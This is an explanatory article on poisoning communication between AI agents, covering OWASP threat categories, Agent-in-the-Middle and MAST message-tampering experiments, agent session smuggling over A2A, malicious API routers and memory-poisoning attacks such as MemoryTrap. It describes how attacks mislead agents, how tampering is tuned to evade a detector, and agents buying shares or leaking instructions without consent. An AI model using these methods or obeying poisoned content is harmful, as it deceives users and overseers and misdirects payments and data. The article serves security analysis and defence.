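# Poisoned communication between AI agents: shared data stores, email, APIs and message authentication

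## What does it mean to poison the communication between AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a job and pass work and information to one another. In communication poisoning, an attacker puts false or malicious content into a channel, meaning any route by which content reaches an agent, and the agents that read it treat it as true or act on it. The attacker may never directly contact the agent that does the damage.

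### Agents, tool calls and contexts

There is no standard definition of an agent. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, acknowledges this in AIVSS, its system for scoring the severity of agent risks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls external tools, and updates its state or memory based on the results.

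An AI agent's model only produces text. To look up a supplier's address, it outputs a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Two open standards cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another.

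A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the exchange so far and whatever the tools have returned. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, which the surrounding software copies into the context when they look relevant. The model has no other information about the current task. If a tool returns a wrong account number, the model has nothing to check it against unless something else in the context contradicts it.

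In larger systems one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to specialised agents and collects their results. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agent systems, gives an example from software operations in which a coordinating agent oversees one agent that plans deployments, another that monitors performance and a third that handles rollbacks. A specialised agent receives its assignment as text in its context, alongside the text of every document and tool result it uses.

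### Why models mix up data and instructions

A language model processes its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers show where the developer's instructions end and where a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. No separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in a tool's output as an instruction.

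Databases have a similar problem. An attacker can type part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written application will pass it to the database to run. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the database fixes the command first and then takes the form's text purely as a value, so nothing in the form can become part of the command. Current language models have no separate input for text that can only be treated as data. Adding one would be hard because much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting on what it reads. For example, a supplier's request to send future letters to a new address is data, but the agent also ought to act on it.

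Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker with no right to instruct an agent hides instructions in content the agent will read while doing its task. Earlier work had assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the attack under this name in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions", so an attacker can plant prompts in material the application is likely to retrieve.

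A poisoned message does not have to contain an instruction. A false notice that a supplier has changed banks looks like ordinary business information, but it can cause an agent to send money to the wrong account, just as a hidden command could. A filter that searches for commands will not flag it.

### A purchasing system with four agents

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents. An inbox agent reads email from suppliers. A records agent keeps a shared table of each supplier's name, contact person and bank account. A payment agent calls the bank's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the bank. An orchestrator directs the other three.

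On a normal day, a paper merchant emails an invoice for €4,800. The inbox agent extracts the merchant's name, the amount and the invoice number and sends them to the orchestrator. The orchestrator gets the merchant's account number from the records agent and sends the payment agent an order to pay. The payment agent calls the bank's API and reports the response. If the merchant writes to say it has moved its account, the inbox agent passes this on and the records agent updates the merchant's row.

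An attacker wants the €4,800. The inbox agent reads strangers' mail but cannot move money, while the payment agent can move money but never sees the mail. This division of duties limits what a single hijacked agent can do, but the payment agent depends entirely on information from the other agents.

Two published scenarios resemble this one. In an OWASP example, an indirect prompt injection leads a business assistant to replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, relying on the assistant, wires the money. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because a poisoned memory entry has influenced its check. A finance employee then approves the fraudulent payment. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than reported thefts. In both, a person makes the final decision, which the invented company leaves to an agent.

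### Where the content enters

An attacker can use three kinds of channel. The first is direct messages between agents, such as the orchestrator's order to the payment agent. These messages may cross a network, wait in a message queue or stay inside a single program. According to Sotiropoulos, multi-agent systems exchange plans and results over internal connections that neither protect the messages nor verify who sent them.

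A shared store is a database, file, memory or message board that more than one agent reads or writes. In the purchasing system, it is the supplier table. The writer and the reader don't have to exchange messages, and months can pass between the writing and the reading. For example, a false account number entered in March does its harm when the next invoice arrives in June. Every agent that looks up that row also gets the false number.

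Email, the bank's API and other outside systems differ from both because the company does not run them. The company can decide which agents may write to its supplier table, but it can't control who writes to its inbox, which is partly meant for mail from strangers.

Poisoned content can move from one of these routes to another. For example, an agent can receive a false change of bank details by email and send it to the orchestrator in a direct message. The false details can then be saved in the supplier table and used in a payment order, by which point they look like the company's own data. The type of channel shows where the content entered, but how far it spreads depends on how the agents pass it on.

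### Who can put it there

Four attacker positions cover most of the cases.

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only submit content. In the purchasing system, this person has no password or access to the company's network and can only send email. Anyone in the world can do this at almost no cost.

An attacker who can alter traffic sits on the path between two agents, perhaps controlling a network device or the queue that holds their messages. They can read, delay or delete the payment order, change its account number, or send a second copy. This position is harder to reach than the inbox but gives precise control over what one agent receives from another.

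A compromised agent is already a member of the system. The attacker may have stolen its keys, replaced its software, or steered its model through an injected instruction. Its messages go out under its real identity, so they pass other agents' identity checks. Because an injected instruction can be enough to compromise an agent, an outsider can gain this position with one successful email.

An attacker who compromises a service can poison the answers it returns to agents. A compromised bank API, for example, could confirm payments that never happened. The attacker may also alter a tool's description or specification. In AIVSS, OWASP describes instructions hidden from people in a tool's description but still processed by models, and small changes to an API's specification that cause agents to misunderstand what the tool does.

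An attacker can move from one position to another. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's descriptor, the file that lists an agent's name and abilities. Other agents accept the fake and begin to send it coordination messages. The attacker starts as an outsider but gains the standing of a member because the registration process checks too little.

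### Four questions about a message

Suppose the payment agent receives an order to pay €4,800 to a given account for the merchant's invoice. Whether it should comply depends on four questions that people easily confuse.

An agent that receives an order first needs to know whether it came from the orchestrator or from someone using the orchestrator's name. It also needs to know whether anyone changed the order on the way, since a real order with a different account number is as useful to a thief as a forged one. Finally, it needs to know whether the order is current. An attacker who captures a valid order and resends it unchanged, which is called replay, may get the same invoice paid twice. Cryptographic checks can answer all three questions if the keys are sound and there is some record of which messages have already arrived.

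The message must still be true and authorised, which here means that the merchant really holds that account and that someone with the right to spend the money approved this payment. The recipient can't confirm either from the message alone, because that requires checking with the merchant's bank and against the company's own rules.

Whether a message is true is also separate from whether it is authorised. An invoice can be accurate even though nobody authorised the order, and a manager can approve a payment to a false account number copied from a fraudulent email. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into misusing it. OWASP applies the term to agents that hold more privileges than the person behind a request and cannot tell properly authorised requests from injected ones. The payment agent is a confused deputy whenever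 it makes a payment based on a stranger's email.

The agent that sends a message may not have written its content. The inbox agent sent the notice about the merchant's new account, but the words came from whoever wrote the email. Checking the last sender does not identify that author, so the system also needs provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and what it was derived from.

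### How OWASP classifies the threat

OWASP lists Agent Communication Poisoning as T12 of its 17 threats. It defines the threat as attackers manipulating the channels between agents to inject false information, misdirect decisions and corrupt the knowledge that agents share. OWASP separates this from the older problem of poisoned training data, which is static. T12 targets data that changes while the system runs.

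Five scenarios illustrate the definition. In the first, an attacker feeds misleading information into agents' exchanges and gradually steers the group towards the wrong objectives. In the second, the attacker forges messages that report a consensus among agents, exploiting weak authentication to gain access. In the third, false data spreads from agent to agent, either slowly enough to escape notice or in a rapid cascade. In the fourth, the attacker intercepts and modifies messages in transit, or delays them. In the fifth, small disturbances to the agents' decision-making create artificial disagreements until the group can no longer solve problems together.

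OWASP's category is therefore wider than its name. Holding up a message degrades the system but puts nothing false into it.

OWASP proposes countering T12 with cryptographic message authentication, rules for validating what agents send, monitoring for unusual exchanges, and agreement among several agents before any critical decision. A longer playbook adds encryption, trust scores for agents, limits on which roles may talk to each other, and caps on how much an agent may do. If an agent misbehaves, operators should isolate it together with its message history and memory. They should also look for actions that one agent refused and another later approved.

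The playbook gives no measurements for any of this, and some items fit the scenarios poorly. For example, agreement among agents is listed as a defence, yet two of the five scenarios are attacks on agreement. In the purchasing system, three agents could all confirm the merchant's account number by reading the same false row. Research offers limited help, because work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1 among the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed.

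Neighbouring categories in OWASP's list partly overlap with communication poisoning. Memory Poisoning (T1) covers false or malicious data in an agent's short-term or long-term memory. Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16) covers flaws in MCP, A2A and similar protocols, or in the software that implements them. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T16, a malicious agent exploits a missing check in an A2A exchange to get a sensitive action, such as deleting data, carried out without the user's consent.

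The third neighbour is Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, entry ASI07 in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, explains it as messages that an attacker can spoof, alter or replay, which matches the first three questions above. His summary also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", a check on what a message means, which partly covers the fourth. T12 describes what an attacker does to the agents' information, while ASI07 describes the missing protection that makes it possible.

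| Category | What defines it | A case in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| T12, Agent Communication Poisoning | False or disruptive interference in exchanges between agents | The inbox agent passes on a false change of bank details |
| T1, Memory Poisoning | False or malicious content in what an agent remembers | The false account number stays in the supplier table |
| T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | A flaw in a protocol or its implementation | A payment goes through because the software skips a consent check |
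| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Missing protection for messages between agents | The payment agent accepts last month's order a second time |

OWASP's threat categories overlap as soon as agents share anything. In one scenario for T1, an attacker enters incorrect refund policies in memory that several customer-service agents consult, which is hard to tell apart from the corruption of shared knowledge in T12. The T12 scenario about interference with the channel relies on weaknesses in communication protocols, which T16 covers. OWASP says some repetition in the AIVSS risk list is intentional, because the risks have common causes and reinforce each other.

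The overlap makes it harder to tell how often such attacks happen, because one incident can count under several headings or under a heading with a different name. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the Top 10 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and attached a named incident to six of the ten entries. ASI07 was not among the six, although they insisted that none of the risks was theoretical. Their example for Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) was EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data. A similar email to the purchasing company's inbox agent would fall under ASI01 on arrival. It would also fall under T12 once the inbox agent passed its contents on, and under T1 once the records agent stored them.

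## What can an attacker do by altering messages on their way between agents?

An attacker who controls the queue between the purchasing company's orchestrator and its payment agent can alter a correct order after the orchestrator sends it, so that the payment agent carries out a false one. The attacker doesn't need to compromise either the orchestrator or the payment agent to do this.

### How Agent-in-the-Middle works

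*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) named this attack Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), and later studies build on its experiment. The paper describes a multi-agent system as a set of agents, the links that determine which agents may send to which, and the messages sent along them. In a chain of three agents, for instance, the second receives only from the first and sends only to the third. The description leaves out tools and databases.

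The attacker picks one victim agent and can read and change only the messages it receives, with no access to its instructions, the other agents or the other links. The attacker knows what task the group is working on, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. The victim's role also limits the damage. An agent that only analyses user requirements can't put malicious code into the finished program, so the attacker has to make it write something that influences the agents that work after it.

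The attacker uses a separate language model for this. At exchange t, that model reads the messages on their way to the victim (Mₜ), its own previous instruction (Iₜ₋₁) and the attacker's goal (G). It judges how far the previous instruction moved the group towards the goal and writes a new one:

Iₜ = A(Iₜ₋₁, Mₜ, G)

where A is the attacker's model. The victim reads the new instruction and sends its reply to the other agents as usual. In a debate their answers then come back to the victim, so the attacker can see whether they are going along and adjust. In a one-way chain no answers come back, and the loop has less to work with.

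He and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building groups of conversing agents. Unless they were comparing models, both the agents and the attacker ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They arranged the agents in four structures:

- a chain of three agents
- a tree with two parents, each with two children
- a complete structure, in which three agents all talk to each other
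- a random structure of four agents, with new links for every task.

In the chain and the tree, the last agent submits the answer. In the other two, a separate model reads the whole discussion and decides.

The tasks were biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. In the denial-of-service version, the attacker tried to make the group refuse the task. In the targeted version, the attacker tried to make the group shift its MMLU answer by four letters, so that B became F, or add to its program a function that scanned the names of the user's files and folders.

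The MMLU questions only offer answers A to D, and the attack succeeds when the group gives an answer that isn't one of them. Such an answer is conspicuous, which makes a high success rate more surprising. But that rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could swap one plausible answer for another.

### What the attack achieved

In AutoGen, the targeted attack succeeded on 93.1% of the biology questions in the chain and 43.9% in the complete structure. On HumanEval, it succeeded more than 95% of the time in both structures. He and colleagues suggest this is because an extra function doesn't interfere with the program the user asked for, so the other agents have little reason to object. Attacks meant to make the group refuse succeeded 94.9% of the time on biology, even in the complete structure.

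Their explanation is that every later agent in the chain inherits whatever the victim was led to write, while agents in the complete structure can challenge it. But the 43.9% comes from attacking the second of three agents that speak in a fixed order. When the victim spoke last, success rose to 95.3%, slightly higher than in the chain, presumably because the other agents had less chance to object before the judge decided. The victim's position mattered less in the tree, where success was 40.7% for a child and 67.4% for a parent, which is closer to the final answer.

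Success also depended on how forcefully the attacker's model wrote. He et al. prepared three versions of its prompt, each with stronger claims of expertise, more evidence and a more insistent tone than the last. The main results all use the strongest version. The mildest succeeded on 13.6% of the biology questions in the complete structure.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. For the targeted attack on biology in Camel, the main results give 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete structure, but the comparison of victim positions reverses these figures. The persuasiveness results match the second version, so 68.2% for the tree is probably right. In the comparison of models, He and colleagues report 43.9% for a GPT-3.5 attacker in AutoGen's complete structure and 57.9% for a GPT-4o attacker, but the main results give 43.9% for GPT-4o. Their finding that stronger attacking models do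 better is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems whose agents play the staff of a software company, again trying to add the file-scanning function. In MetaGPT the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim's role and the set of tasks. In ChatDev it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when the victim was the chief product officer or the chief executive.

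He and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two systems organise their work. MetaGPT is a chain with no step that monitors or corrects the messages. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, which leaves less room for an outside instruction. The technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, so they can still get the function into the program. The two roles that scored zero were therefore a poor route for inserting code. An attacker who wanted to change what the product was supposed to do might have succeeded more often through the product officer, but the experiment didn't test this.

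### How much the arrangement of agents matters

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, found that the attack still worked on newer models when they repeated it as a baseline for testing a defence. They rebuilt the attack from the published description because the original code was not public. They used Gemma-4-31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025. The code attack succeeded every time in AutoGen, whatever the structure. In MetaGPT, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on 90% of HumanEval and 100% of MBPP.

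The MMLU results are another matter. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the targeted attack succeeded.

| Framework and study | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, He and colleagues | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| AutoGen, Lun and colleagues | 20.1 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Camel, He and colleagues | 81.7 | 48.7 or 68.2 | 68.2 or 48.7 | 52.4 |
| Camel, Lun and colleagues | 89.8 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 3.1 |

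In AutoGen the order is reversed, so the chain is the safest structure and the complete one is the most vulnerable. In Camel the chain is still the most vulnerable, but the tree is almost immune.

The two studies measure slightly different things. Lun and colleagues used 707 questions from across science and technology, while He and colleagues used only biology and physics questions. Lun and colleagues also counted any answer that the manipulation made wrong, whereas He and colleagues counted only answers that gave the shifted letter. Lun and colleagues call their success rates against undefended systems indicative only, because the rates depend on how they rebuilt the attack. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that complete structures are more dangerous, but better evidence against a general rule that chains are the weakest. Lun and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a system's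 robustness from its structure.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, better explain what matters. They tampered with one link at a time in eight structures, using five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4. A language model rewrote the messages on that link into relevant but incorrect information, and everything else ran normally. They counted an attack as successful only if the group had solved the same task correctly without tampering.

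One of their tests used a customer-service system in which five agents decide on refunds, exchanges and warranty repairs. Tampering succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, their name for the complete structure. When the agents were identical debaters answering the same question, tampering succeeded about 7% of the time on average in the most vulnerable structure.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the information each agent has. The customer-service agents see only the records their role requires. If someone alters the database agent's report about a purchase, the supervisor has nothing to compare it with and may approve a refund it should have denied. The debaters, by contrast, all have the question and can redo the work. The purchasing company is closer to the customer-service case, because the payment agent cannot look up the merchant's account.

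Some links are also far more vulnerable than others within the same structure. In customer service, the most vulnerable 20% of links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Li and colleagues could predict many of these links from the system's layout and from harmless test runs, in which they removed a link or blanked out its messages and measured how much worse the group performed. An attacker could use the same method. When Li and colleagues tampered with two links at once, they succeeded 48% of the time with the links this method ranked highest, compared with 35% for links chosen at random.

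*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) reports a comparable effect for a different attack from altering messages, in which an agent inside the group is malicious. Among six agents, the attack succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star network, 33% in a complete network and 24% from the edge of the star, averaged over six model families.

The studies suggest that two things matter: how close the altered message is to the final decision, and whether anyone who reads it has independent information. The shape of the network affects both but doesn't fully determine them. None of the studies cover the leading commercial models of 2026, so the rates for those models are unknown.

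### Tampering that stays inconspicuous

AiTM relies on forceful instructions to persuade its victim, and a monitoring system can look for those. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) introduces a quieter method called MAST. The attacker makes small changes over several rounds of conversation instead of pushing hard in one message. To do this, the attacker must control some of the links between agents and be able to watch the system for a long time.

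The attacker's model first chooses an overall goal that suits the group's task. In each round, it reads the intercepted messages, picks a target agent and decides how to alter that agent's incoming message. It can also leave the messages unchanged in a round, which lowers the risk of detection.

Ordinary language models were bad at this kind of planning, so Yan and colleagues trained one for it. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries sequences of moves, favoring those that have scored well but still exploring neglected ones. Each move was one act of tampering in a simulated group of agents. After each move, a scoring model based on GPT-4o estimated how far the group had strayed from its task. The search produced about 20,000 pairs of better and worse moves per training round. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to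 prefer the better move in each pair.

The altered message must also resemble the original. The method converts both texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score for the subject, predicate and object must be at least 0.80, and the score for the whole message must exceed 0.92. If the altered text fails either test, the attacker lets the original through.

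A message can pass both tests and still mislead. In one example, the attacker's model changed some quantitative relationships in the agents' reasoning about a physics question. It did this in the first two rounds and changed nothing in the third, but the agents carried the errors forward and agreed on a wrong answer. A payment order with a changed account number would probably pass both tests too, since almost all of its text stays the same.

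In the main experiment, the agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The same model also served as a detector, checking whether each message fitted its sender, was relevant to the task and contained anything malicious or odd. Yan and colleagues tested six sets of tasks in three structures: a chain, a hierarchy and a flat group of agents discussing as equals.

| | Attack success (%) | Stealth score (higher means less detected) |
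|---|---|---|
| MAST | 71.8 to 95.3 | 67.5 to 82.6 |
| AiTM, targeted version | 47.6 to 81.8 | 29.6 to 48.5 |

Training accounted for most of MAST's success, which fell to between 32% and 36% without it. When altered messages no longer had to stay close to the original meaning, success on MMLU rose slightly, from 80.7% to 84.5%, but the stealth score dropped from 71.7 to 52.1.

The comparison favours MAST in two ways. Yan and colleagues averaged AiTM's results over its three levels of persuasiveness, whereas He and colleagues had used the strongest level for their main results. MAST also chose its own goal for each task and succeeded if that goal appeared in the output, so it could pick easier goals. MAST's stealth result is more convincing than its higher success rates, although even at its best it did not escape the detector entirely.

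Stronger agents resisted MAST better. In a chain, its success rate on MMLU fell from 81.6% with Llama agents to 63.7% with GPT-4o and 67.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yan and colleagues describe such drops as marginal, but 18 percentage points is substantial. On the coding tasks of MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for groups of agents, MAST succeeded most often in the hierarchy, which is another exception to the idea that chains are the weakest structure.

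### A malicious partner in the conversation

The attacker may also be the agent at the other end. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one version of this attack "agent session smuggling". Underhill (2025) reported the discovery in *When AI Agents Go Rogue* on 3 November 2025.

The attack uses sessions, a feature of the A2A protocol that lets two agents carry on an exchange in which both keep track of what came before. A client agent first sends an ordinary request to a remote agent. While supposedly working on the request, the remote agent sends the client additional questions or instructions, then delivers the answer the client asked for. A person using the client agent normally sees only this final answer.

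Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In both, the user asked for news about the AI market and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, the tools it could use and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, none of which the user had asked for.

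In the second demonstration, the research assistant delivered the news summary but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's consent. The attacker needed to know which tools the financial assistant had, and the first attack can reveal them.

Because the remote agent runs on a language model, it can adapt its next message to the client's last reply, much as AiTM's attacking model does. Ordinary MCP servers are less able to do this because they usually handle each tool call separately and don't use a model themselves.

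Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A, and the same approach could work with any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed, and Unit 42 had not seen it used outside the laboratory. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. The purchasing company would be more exposed if its inbox agent began negotiating directly with suppliers' agents.

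### Whether encryption already prevents this

The main objection to this research is that encrypted connections solved the problem long ago. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, prevents someone on the network from reading messages or changing them unnoticed. The objection is correct for attacks that depend on eavesdropping between two servers. He and colleagues motivate AiTM partly with such a case, where agents run on different servers and communicate over a vulnerable network. A correctly configured TLS connection would stop that attacker. Some systems may lack even this protection, though, and Hossain and colleagues note that agents often identify each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, which an attacker can imitate.

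TLS protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, which are often not the agents themselves. A message broker, a service that receives messages and passes them on, may decrypt each message and encrypt it again before forwarding it. This is Lun and colleagues' main answer to the objection about TLS. Anyone who controls the broker can alter a payment order even though both connections are properly encrypted. A digital signature from the sending agent would reveal the change.

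There is evidence that intermediaries have abused this position, although it concerns traffic between agents and their models. Many developers reach commercial models through an API router, a service that offers models from several companies through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router, by design, holds the full text of every request and response. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) investigated routers that people were using. According to the summary in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

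Fu and colleagues then had a router tamper with models' replies to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. In the simplest version of the attack, the router replaced the model's reply with a malicious tool call. In more careful versions, it also rewrote the accompanying explanation to match the call. None of the agents resisted any version without additional protection. That is unsurprising, because an agent that receives only the router's copy of a reply can't compare it with what the model wrote.

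Encryption is also irrelevant when all the agents run on one machine. According to Yan and colleagues, AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly pass messages through function calls or between processes on the same computer, so there may be no network connection to encrypt. But an attacker who can change those messages probably already controls the program or the computer and could rewrite the agents' instructions directly, so tampering with messages adds little. The experiments mostly don't test whether an attacker could get this access. Lun and colleagues, for example, simulated the interception inside a single program. Their success rates measure what happens once an attacker can alter messages, not how often an attacker could get that far.

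TLS doesn't protect an agent from a malicious agent at the other end of the connection, even when it works as intended. In Unit 42's demonstrations, an encrypted connection would have carried the research assistant's instructions to the financial assistant intact, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that the research assistant sent them.

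## How does false content in a shared data store reach the agents that read it?

A false entry in a shared data store stays there until an agent looks it up, so the attacker does not have to act at a particular moment. By contrast, an attacker who wants to alter a payment order in transit must control the link while the order is crossing it.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes an agent's memory with two operations. Before session t, a retrieval function ρ selects stored material to add to the context, given the user's request xₜ. After the session, an update function U adds whatever the software extracts from τₜ, the record of the agent's work:

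cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where M is the content of the memory and c is the part that the agent gets to read. The benchmark's attacker changes a tool's answer in one session and can't touch the memory software, the user's requests or any later answers. The false answer becomes part of τ, U may write it into M, and from then on ρ can return it. The benchmark uses one agent. If several agents share M, a write by any of them changes what the others can retrieve.

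### From writing an entry to acting on it

An attacker can sometimes write to the store directly, for example by uploading a document, but often only needs to use the agent in the ordinary way. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* introduced an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent questions and reads its answers. The agent saves records of these exchanges, as it does for every user, and retrieves them as examples when someone else asks about a related subject. According to *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence, MINJA got its records into shared memories about 98% of the time. *SMSR* also says this is hard to prevent because agents build up useful knowledge through the same route, so a company can't close it without giving up the memory.

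In many systems, a language model picks out what looks worth keeping and rewrites it before storing it. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that input is stored directly, so they may succeed less often on these systems than their reported rates suggest. Its own attack survives the rewriting by disguising a key phrase as a name, because models tend to copy names exactly. They would probably copy an account number exactly too. Rewriting can also help the attacker by removing signs of where a claim came from. For example, "A stranger's email claims that the merchant has changed banks" can turn into "The merchant's account number is …".

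The next step is retrieval. A vector database converts entries and requests into vectors, as the MAST attack did with messages, and ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

where q is the vector for the request and m is the vector for an entry. The software puts the k highest-ranking entries into the context, and k is often small. This ranking takes no account of truth or origin. A false statement about the merchant's account resembles a question about that account just as closely as the true one does. An attacker who plants several similar entries may also push the true one out of the top k.

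Some attacks fail even after the entry is in the context, because the model doesn't act on it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that poisoned less than 0.1% of the entries in a store, succeeded at retrieval 81.2% of the time, but the whole attack succeeded only 62.6% of the time. Both figures depend on a specially optimised trigger phrase in the user's request.

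*An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, found a wider gap between reading a false entry and repeating it. An attacker trained by trial and error learned to plant believable entries that ranked high in searches. The agent under attack had tools for looking up the facts, and it frequently read the false entry but still gave the true value. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents that could redo the work were much harder to mislead with altered messages.

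### Databases, files, tables and message boards

Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, note that the usual names for kinds of memory, such as semantic, episodic and short-term, mostly describe how long the memory lasts. For an attacker, who can write to the memory and what triggers an agent to read it matter just as much. The table compares typical arrangements, though individual products differ.

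| Store | Who can write | What triggers reading | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector database | Agents that save their results, and often anyone who can upload a document or question an agent | A request similar in meaning to the entry | Until someone deletes it or it expires, though other entries may outrank it |
| Plain memory file | The agent, the user, and any program running under the user's account | The start of a session, whatever the task | Until someone edits the file |
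| Shared table | Agents and staff with write permission | A lookup of that particular row | Until an update overwrites it |
| Message board | Every agent that may post | An agent checking for new posts or searching old ones | As long as the board keeps posts, though older ones drop out of view |

A false row in a supplier table affects every payment to that supplier and no others. The effects of a poisoned entry in a vector database are harder to predict because it can turn up in tasks that its author never thought of. An agent reads a false entry in its memory file whatever the task is about. A post on a message board can reach many agents within minutes, but its effect then fades unless one of them saves or repeats it.

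Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively were easier to exploit. Their paper, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sorts memory poisoning into six classes of attack that use four ways of writing to memory.

### MemoryTrap, an attack on memory files

Researchers at Cisco demonstrated an attack, which they call MemoryTrap, on the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It begins when a user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the additional packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One of the packages runs a script during installation, which the package manager normally allows.

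The script overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of this file into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gives the most weight. The script also changes a global setting so that a command runs before each user prompt and adds its output to the context. Finally, it edits the user's command-line settings to turn automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

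Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. Cisco then planted false security rules and asked where to store a secret access key. The agent recommended the project's source code, where anyone with a copy could read the key, and gave no warning.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* presents MemoryTrap as evidence that one poisoned memory object can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Cisco's own account demonstrates only persistence across projects, sessions and restarts on one machine, and mentions effects on team members as a possible consequence. In the interview, Cisco researcher Idan Habler says only that an infected object might reach another user's chat or a subagent.

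The attacker in this case also needs to run code under the user's account, which already allows a great deal of damage. Anthropic took a similar view when Cisco reported the problem, as it treats the user's account as fully trusted and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. It still removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the people who found the problem calls this the right fix for that attack path but warns that other tools may still trust their stored context in the same way.

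### The travel assistant

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint, Faizan describes a hypothetical attack that needs no malicious software. The target is a company assistant that can browse the web and remembers booking instructions. An attacker publishes a page of travel advice containing text, hidden from human visitors, that names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant's browser tool extracts the hidden text along with the rest of the page, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake provider.

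Faizan calls this a concept, and the accompanying Forcepoint program is a simplified simulation with no language model. Fixed text patterns pick out the claim to be remembered, a keyword list determines what is relevant, and the vulnerable "agent" repeats whatever it finds. The program illustrates the path clearly, but it is not evidence that a current model would save the claim or follow it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that memory poisoning has been demonstrated against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those demonstrations are better evidence of a practical risk than the simulation.

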